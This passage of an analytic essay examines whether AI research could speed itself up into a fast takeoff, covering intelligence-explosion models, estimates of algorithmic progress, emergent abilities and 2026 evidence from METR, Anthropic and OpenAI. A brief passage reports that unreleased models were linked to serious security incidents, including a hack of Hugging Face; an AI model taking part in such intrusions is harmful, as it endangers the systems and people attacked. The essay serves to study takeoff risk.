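Data might run out too. Chan and colleagues report that from 2028 the supply of text on the internet will probably grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. AI can get around this in mathematics and programming by attempting problems and learning from whether it succeeds. This method suits AI research well, because an AI can change a program, run it and measure the result. Biology is harder, since many experiments are slow and expensive.

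AI could therefore speed up AI research long before it outdid people at everything else. Most models of this loop measure only efficiency, meaning how much work an AI can do with a given amount of computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that these models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leave out any gain in intelligence. He thinks they give a useful lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making themselves smarter. But he doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's kind of AI good at tasks with no clear way to score the answers.

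Some parts of AI research may also continue to need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by dividing research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do. Suppose researchers now spend 10 per cent of their time on tasks that AI cannot do. If AI did everything else instantly, they could spend all their time on those tasks, and research would be ten times as fast. It could not get any faster until AI took over some of those tasks as well. If only 1 per cent of the work needed people, research could be at most a hundred times as fast.

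This objection is strong against an endless explosion but weak against a fast takeoff, because even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one. Chan and colleagues also cite a model in which AI takes over software and hardware research quickly enough to cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But they know of no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow down the rest.

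### The time it takes to go round the loop

In the example with r = 2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the model predicts infinite efficiency after about 20 months. Hardly anyone expects this to happen. Researchers usually assume that some physical limit will prevent it, but Ord found a more basic problem with the prediction.

In equations like the one behind the example, improvement is continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, somebody has to design, train and start using a better AI before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If a generation always takes at least a month, at most 20 generations fit into 20 months. Each adds a finite amount, so efficiency cannot become infinite in that time.

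Growth runs up to a vertical line on the graph only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers and then work twice as fast themselves. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and infinitely many fit into four years. But if the generations last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so no vertical line appears even though the generation time shrinks towards zero.

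Doubling time can be misleading. If each generation takes three months but brings a bigger gain than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays at three months. Growth would then be faster than exponential but would not become infinite in finite time. Ord considers this much more likely than growth that does, because generation times probably cannot fall anywhere near zero. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting its software tools, take seconds but improve only a small part of the system. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

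Ord sketches how an explosion might unfold under this limit. Growth would speed up as AI took over more of the research and generations became shorter. Once generations could not get any shorter, growth would settle into a steady exponential, much faster than today's. It would eventually level off as the AIs approached some limit on their abilities.

Ord's result rules out one extreme form of explosion, but it leaves most of the frightening forms possible and does not make a fast takeoff unlikely. If each generation took a month and doubled efficiency, efficiency would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Ord warns that just making AI research ten times as fast would be dangerous, even if the shape of the curve never changed.

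Training time is probably the most important limit on the loop. Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more. With r = 2, the fourth doubling in the example would take less time than that. Labs could partly avoid the delay by repeatedly improving a model they had already trained, or by finding ways to train a new one with less computation, but nobody knows how much these methods could reduce it.

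If training stayed slow while research sped up, each new model would include many more improvements than the last. Ord worries that such large differences between releases would leave people no chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful AIs.

### Why the loop would favour the leading labs

The number of AI researchers a group can run depends on how many chips it has. Even if one chip were enough to run an AI as capable as a human researcher, as Byrnes expects of brain-like AI, a small group with ten chips could run only ten, while a lab with 100,000 chips could run 100,000. Outsiders could still discover useful methods, but they would find it much harder to keep using AI researchers to speed up AI research.

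The loop could also make a takeoff local without any jump. Suppose a rival starts the process in the r = 2 example four months after the leader and copies nothing from it. When the rival starts, the leader's software is about 1.5 times as efficient as when it began. By the time the leader's software has improved a thousandfold, the rival's has improved only about twentyfold, putting the leader about fifty times ahead. If r were 1, the same four-month lead would never put the leader more than about 1.6 times ahead.

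A lead that looks minor at today's pace could become decisive if research sped up, even if rivals could have made each of the leader's discoveries a few months later. Copying and a minimum generation time would both narrow that lead.

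## Has AI progressed in small steps or large ones?

Research can speed itself up only if there are enough improvements left to find, and past progress gives some idea of what they might be like. If AI has advanced through thousands of small refinements, a huge workforce of AI researchers could probably find the next ones faster. If it has advanced mainly through a few big ideas, that workforce might spend most of its time on refinements that add little.

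Older evidence favours small steps. In 2013 Katja Grace looked at several decades of progress in areas such as chess, Go and physics simulation. She found that better algorithms had contributed between 50% and about 100% as much as better hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports her finding that improvements "tend to be incremental" and form a fairly smooth curve over the years.

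### Measuring algorithms by the computation they save

To measure progress in algorithms, researchers usually choose a level of performance and compare how much computation models needed to reach it in different years. By 2019, for example, they could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with 44 times less computation.

The usual measure of a language model's performance is loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text, averaged over a large sample. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient. The computing power that developers used grew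 about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion times.

The curve looks smooth partly because Ho and colleagues assumed that efficiency grows at a constant rate. They noted that their method could not reliably measure single innovations or short periods. When they allowed the rate to change once, the clearest difference came at the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. They estimated that the transformer alone made training about 7 times as efficient, equal to nearly two years of progress, though the plausible range was 3 to 46 times. They also warned that they had not directly observed an efficiency gain of 22,000 times, or even 10,000, in their data.

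### Two changes account for most of the gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual improvements. They built a small modern transformer, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer parts helped only a little. A better way of representing word order made training 1.44 times as efficient, and better schedules for adjusting the learning rate improved efficiency by less than 5 per cent.

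Small gains can still produce a large one if they multiply. Ten improvements of 1.5 times each would make training 58 times as efficient. But the gains in these experiments did not multiply fully. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes at once, they measured a combined gain of only 1.33 times, compared with the 3.43 times expected if the separate gains multiplied. They compared this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

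Even with published estimates for better data and other changes that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, the total for small models came to less than 100 times, far short of 22,000. To find the rest, they compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a design common in language models before the transformer. Both designs improve with more computation, but the transformer improves faster, so the LSTM needs more and more extra computation to match it.

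Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as the old one in a training run of 10¹⁷ operations, and its advantage doubles each time the run becomes ten times larger. A competing improvement makes training three times as efficient at every size. The competing improvement is better at 10¹⁷ operations, but the new method is better at 10¹⁸, where it is four times as efficient as the old one.

| Size of training run, in operations | Gain from the new method | Gain from the competing improvement |
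|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 2 times | 3 times |
| 10¹⁹ | 8 times | 3 times |
| 10²¹ | 32 times | 3 times |
| 10²³ | 128 times | 3 times |

A group that could afford only the smallest run would choose the wrong method. By the largest run, the new method's gain looks like seven separate doublings of efficiency, even though the method is the same as in the smallest run.

Gundlach and colleagues think much of the apparent progress in language models happened this way. They extrapolated their results to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they treat as typical of the frontier in 2023, although GPT-4 used over a thousand times more. At that size, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360 times since 2012. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. Because these gains multiply, their shares are best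 compared using logarithms. By that measure, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the total and the Chinchilla rule for 16 per cent. They conclude that progress consists of long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture.

The exact figures are uncertain. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the trend to about 100,000 times as much computation. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930 times, about twice the current estimate. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, and a well-tuned LSTM might do better. But the main finding would hold even if the transformer's gain were half the estimated 352 times.

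### Was the transformer a jump?

Whether the transformer counts as a jump by AI Impacts' definition depends on how fast algorithms were improving before it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, puts the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 91 times at the scale of 2017. At Ho and colleagues' rate, this equals a little over four years of progress in algorithms, well short of the ten-year minimum for a jump. But their rate already includes the transformer's contribution. If algorithms otherwise improved by only about 30 per cent a year, the same gain would equal about 17 years of progress.

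Whether algorithms appear to improve can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of ever-larger modern transformers that all use the same algorithm. The series becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer of the same size.

The transformer was a large step in method, but it improved AI's abilities fairly gradually. Its advantage grew as companies spent more on training, so most of the benefit arrived over the next several years. It also favoured rich companies, because developers with little computing power got much less out of the same idea.

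Some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better, so nobody would find them without large experiments. Forethought argues that more computing power also makes good ideas more obvious. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, the first one someone built, even if built badly, would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that researchers could hardly miss the improvement.

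### Byrnes's account and the replies to it

In February 2026 Byrnes used these findings in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to argue that LLM algorithms have improved much less than people think. He guesses that, apart from the transformer, better learning algorithms have made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He counts other kinds of progress separately. He thinks better data and longer inputs matter a lot, but work on running models efficiently on particular chips has a ceiling, since nobody can use more than 100 per cent of a chip.

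He checked his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggested how this 600-fold saving might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

The split is a guess, but it shows how modest gains from different sources can multiply into a large one. Each of the four factors is below ten and could consist of many smaller improvements.

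One commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a handful of innovations when the field had produced more than 40, including a newer training method called Muon that might double efficiency by itself. A co-author replied that the paper deliberately left out advances after mid-2023. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5 times to 10 times after comments like these.

Another reader thought Byrnes's categories hid the most important recent advance, which was training models to reason by having them attempt problems with checkable answers. Models trained this way can do advanced mathematics and programming that were far beyond earlier models. Byrnes agreed that such changes matter but did not count them as gains in efficiency, so his low figure is a poor guide to how much LLMs have improved overall.

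In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the earlier study, largely accepted the criticism of it. But he thinks software as a whole is improving faster than he used to believe. He estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Ho doubts that the differences between their algorithms could explain this, and suspects that better data account for much of it. He also points out that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain if progress came mainly from using old ideas at a larger scale.

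Estimates based on finished models can be even higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) put the rate of algorithmic progress for models from 2023 to 2025 at 16 to 60 times a year. One reader objected that the result depended on a few unusually inefficient models, such as Grok 3, which later models could easily match with much less computation.

Byrnes cares about this history because it bears on Greenblatt's objection that inefficiency would slow the takeoff. If researchers usually don't take long to get close to the best a method allows, a new kind of AI could mature quickly too. Byrnes thinks LLMs support this view, though he calls the comparison weak evidence.

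### What this means for research that speeds itself up

The estimates of r in the previous section assume that research effort produced the past gains in efficiency. If many of those gains came from using the transformer in larger training runs, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution. Forethought illustrates the difference with the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient with training runs growing as they did, but only 155 times as efficient with runs held at 10¹⁸ operations. The doubling time rises from about seven months to about thirteen.

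A lab that automated its research but could not get more chips might therefore improve more slowly than past trends suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms add nothing until the lab has enough computing power to use them. Even a sudden improvement in algorithms would then not make the lab's AI suddenly more capable.

Ho now thinks a software-driven intelligence explosion is less likely than he once did, but he still gives about a 15 per cent chance that automating AI research would make software 100,000 times as efficient within a year. Automated researchers might find improvements that work without more computation, or make better training data. Forethought adds that the next increase in computing power could open up a new set of ideas, so future progress could be faster or slower than past progress suggests.

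### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Efficiency is a poor guide to what a model can do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) reported that some abilities were absent in small models and appeared once models passed a certain size. They called these abilities "emergent" and said that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

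For example, versions of GPT-3 trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²² operations scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but scores rose sharply once training reached that amount. On an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, but models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

In another test, models had to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given only one example. Its developers suspected that the design or the training method was the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM later passed the test with a similar design and about eight times as much computation as GPT-3. This is a problem for step 2 of the argument, because ordinary scaling produced an ability that experts had thought might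 need a new approach.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had created the suddenness by the way they scored the tests. Many tests give no credit unless the whole answer is right. If an answer has L parts and a model gets each part right with probability p, then, treating the parts as independent:

chance of a fully correct answer ≈ pᴸ

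The table applies this formula to a short task and a long one.

| Chance of getting each part right | Whole answer right, 5 parts | Whole answer right, 50 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | Less than 0.01% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

Some long tasks require a model to get every part right. If its chance of getting each part right rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the model can go from almost always failing such a task to succeeding more often than not, even though its underlying skill may have improved smoothly.

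Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, scores rose smoothly with size. Larger tests also showed that small models sometimes got the whole answer right, which smaller tests had missed.

Later work suggests that this explains many sudden abilities but not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which covered exams and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below about 2.2. The exams showed the same threshold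 even when scoring gave partial credit. Past the threshold, performance improved gradually, so the surprise was mainly when the improvement started.

Researchers still disagree. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusion and points to tasks, such as some kinds of arithmetic and translation, where performance still seems to change suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the suddenness contested.

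### Why smooth loss can hide a sudden change in usefulness

Whether people can use an ability matters more for judging a takeoff than whether it emerges on every measure. All-or-nothing scoring may be a poor way to study how models learn, but real tasks often have all-or-nothing standards. A mathematical proof with one false step is invalid, and a company cannot let an AI manage its accounts unsupervised if it makes a serious mistake every week.

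Loss is also an average over all kinds of text. Most words are easy to predict or matter little, so a model could get much better at the few steps that decide whether a piece of research succeeds while its overall loss barely changed. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that on six tests, loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores had hardly risen.

AI research is a long task. An AI that usually fails halfway through an experiment may save researchers little time, but a slightly more reliable one could run many experiments alone. The table exaggerates this effect, since an AI that notices its mistakes can correct them. Still, the same reasoning suggests that automated research could become useful quite suddenly, even if each new model were only a little better than the last.

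Someone who tracked how often models got each step right might predict this. That would support Hanson's hope of a warning, but only if the people who need the warning can see the measurements.

### A jump from the outside

As Christiano pointed out, gradual progress in a private project can look like a jump to the public. By Greenblatt's earlier figure, AI progress amounts to about a 20-fold increase in effective compute each year. If a lab released a model every three months, each would represent about twice as much effective compute as the last. If it released nothing for eighteen months, the next model would represent about 90 times as much as the last one, even though the lab's own progress had never sped up.

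Some evidence suggests that such a gap exists now. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The report draws on more than two dozen sources, who said the companies had struggled to make these models safe enough to release. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some people think the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

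The public has already seen some of what unreleased models can do. They helped produce the Riemann proof and OpenAI's proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. Axios also linked unreleased models to serious security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So a model can affect the outside world before anyone outside the lab has access to it.

Mills's sources also said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies. This could mean that progress jumped inside the labs too, but researchers might be just as surprised when a steadily improving model suddenly became good enough to finish a long task. Mills gives no test scores or dates that would show how large the gap is, and notes that the internal models do not yet surpass people in nearly every field.

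If the labs release fewer of their best models, public tests will become a worse guide to how close a takeoff is. People outside would need to learn more about what happens inside the labs to stay as well informed as they are now.

### How far "incremental" describes the labs' work

Judged by the number of innovations, AI has progressed mostly in small steps. Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied improved training efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. Building bigger versions of existing models is also incremental, and Ho and colleagues estimated that larger models and more data accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in language models, with better algorithms responsible for the rest.

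The description of AI progress as a series of small steps is much less accurate when judged by the size of the gains. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 per cent of the measured gain in efficiency up to 2023, and both came from Google's researchers. Chinchilla did not require a new kind of model. The reasoning models that followed o1 were another big step. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. That equals a little over two years of progress in algorithms at the rate Ho and colleagues give.

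Step 3 is therefore right about most of the labs' research but wrong about some of the research that mattered most. Step 2 is fairly accurate about loss, which usually falls smoothly. It is much less accurate about what AI can do, because a small improvement can make a model useful for a task it could not finish before.

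## Is AI already speeding up research inside the labs?

If gradual research can speed itself up, the labs' own progress should get faster well before AI overtakes people. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released figures on this of a kind that leading labs had rarely shared. AI clearly does far more of their research than it did a year earlier. It is harder to tell whether AI is improving faster as a result, because other things changed at the same time.

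### What Claude does at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic's AI did 26 per cent of research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. The other figures in the table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI does with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | A share of the work is not a gain in speed |
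| Share of new code that Claude writes | Low single digits, early 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Some code matters much more than the rest |
| Code that a typical engineer adds per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, spring 2026 | Counts quantity, not quality |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, November 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | A Claude model judged success |
| Speeding up a program that trains a small model | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 | Anthropic fixed the goal and the scoring in advance |
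| Choosing a better next step than a researcher did | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Covers only moments when the researcher had gone off course |

If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74 per cent, or smaller, if people hand over the least important tasks first.

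Anthropic also surveyed its staff in March 2026, and 130 people from its research teams estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

Surveys like this are weak evidence. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options (METR 2026). Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Randomised trials would be better, but they have become hard to run because developers who are used to AI keep tasks they would hate to do without it out of the trials.

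Claude has run at least one research project largely by itself. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

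Anthropic also points to the length of the software tasks that AI can reliably complete, which it says now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. Its own examples show this speedup less clearly. Claude models went from tasks that take a person four minutes in March 2024 to tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and to 12-hour tasks a year after that. That is about four and a half doublings in the first year but only three in the second. The newest models are also hard to measure, since METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the most it could measure without new tasks. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports the same difficulty.

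Anthropic largely accepts steps 2 and 3 of the argument against focusing on the labs but draws the opposite conclusion. It writes that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that between them researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at that kind of work. So Anthropic expects progress to compound even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well.

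That conclusion depends on how much routine work contributes to progress. If the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the past gain in efficiency, a lab could automate nearly everything else its researchers do and still wait years for the next big idea.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

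METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

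So Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. That is far short of the ten years of progress AI Impacts requires for a jump. If AI caused the speed-up, the feedback loop has started without the sudden breakthrough that step 1 requires.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. It found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

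Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are also missing, so the public has to trust METR's judgement. The published index covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models already get near-perfect scores on a growing number of them.

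Anthropic's own claims about AI speeding up its research also grew stronger during the year. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By early November it was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its review of Anthropic's risk report or see the unredacted version. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed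 the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### Did Anthropic just catch up with OpenAI?

When METR included models from all developers, it found that progress had become only 1.4 times as fast. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have sped up research. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from training models to reason a year or so later than OpenAI did.

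METR's view that other factors helped to start the acceleration is compatible with this. The disagreement is about why progress has stayed fast. METR credits AI, for reasons that Anthropic redacted. But OpenAI's scores also kept rising at their faster rate after 2024, when AI agents were not yet much use to researchers, so sustained fast progress is not enough to show that AI is responsible. More data should help to settle the matter, because progress should keep accelerating if AI is speeding up its own development, but should continue at a steady rate if the cause was a single improvement in method.

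A single large model might also explain part of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a step up at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Including the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit quite well with a substantial step up at Mythos followed by a moderate acceleration, with the slope becoming 1.63 times as steep.

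Figures for the whole industry can mislead too. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The writer Benjamin Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of the total had increased. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year, and OpenAI three- or fourfold.

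### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

Cotra argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made the researchers there far more than twice as fast.

The first concerns computing power. Suppose effective compute used to double twice a year, once from more computing power and once from better software. To get four doublings a year without buying chips any faster, software has to supply three of them, so it must improve three times as fast as before. If software had supplied two-thirds of the old progress, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times, since AI may not be responsible for all of the speedup.

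Next, Cotra uses a simple model in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

rate of software progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to sustain the new pace rises every month. Cotra's rough estimate is that it currently takes a tenfold increase in labour. This means the equivalent of giving each researcher ten working days per calendar day, not hiring ten times as many employees, who would get in one another's way. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve, which is surprisingly close, though self-reports have the problems that METR described.

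The square root is a convenient assumption. It corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of 2.58 and about zero. A smaller increase in labour would have been enough to double the pace if the elasticity were 2.58, but no increase would have been enough if it were zero.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the doubling as evidence against that last possibility. Progress at Anthropic sped up when labour began growing much faster than before, even though growth in computing power did not speed up in the same way. A shortage of chips could still slow research later. The evidence depends on AI having caused the doubling. If Anthropic was mostly catching up on reasoning models, its researchers may be far less than ten times as productive, and the data are much weaker evidence about bottlenecks.

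### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that models become intelligent by learning to predict a huge body of text, and that most of the methods the labs use only harness that intelligence. On this view, how well a model predicts text is the best single guide to progress.

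Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. What counts is the probability it gave to "chocolate". Over a long text:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

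A model that gave "chocolate" a 10 per cent probability would score 2.30 on that token, and one that gave it 50 per cent would score 0.69. OpenAI calls this score log-perplexity and measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that was not in the models' training data.

Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026). The typical probability the models gave to the right token used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent. The usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each further reduction in loss normally takes more computation than the last.

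This change could have come from one breakthrough in pretraining, many small improvements, much more computing power, or AI doing more of the research. OpenAI's data don't show which of these happened, because they include only a loss and a date for each model. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against the computing power used in training. That would show whether computing power explains the change, but not whether people or AI found the improvements.

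The shape of the loss curve may not distinguish a single breakthrough from a lasting acceleration in research. A breakthrough that helped equally at every scale would cause one sudden drop, after which the loss would fall at its old rate. But the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, and a new method like that could look like a lasting acceleration while a lab trained ever larger models.

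gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks there is a fairly ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* says OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. So OpenAI may have fixed its problems, applied two years of improvements that people had already found, and then used spare computing power to train several larger models in quick succession. If so, incremental human research produced progress that looked quite sudden from outside, and AI labour may have had little to do with it.

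The earlier data fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they came almost three years apart. The much larger GPT-4.5 had already scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5, so some of the recent decline in loss only repeats what OpenAI had achieved with a bigger model.

Part of the bend might come from how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. If the new system splits a file into 10 per cent fewer tokens, the average loss per token rises by 11 per cent even if the model predicts the file equally well. That would hide some of the earlier progress and make the recent decline look steeper. OpenAI also admits that the sample was small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the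 curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Because the sample consists of code, a lab could also lower the loss by training on more code without making its models better at everything else.

### Better predictions and better abilities

Loss also fails to measure much of what makes a model useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and it also falls over time. He considers loss excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not measure what models gain in the second stage of training, when they learn by trial and error to write software and solve scientific problems. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from that stage.

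Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much AI progress is not captured by loss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, ECI scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. About half of the progress in these models therefore came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov is not sure whether this is also true of the closed labs.

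A model's loss can also improve faster than its measured abilities. The trend in OpenAI's loss bent sharply in 2026, but two capability indexes, the ECI and MCI, show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR researchers published on 5 December to explain the gap. Under this hypothesis, models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work on a problem, so a model that predicts better need not score proportionally higher. METR reviewed the hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual reports.

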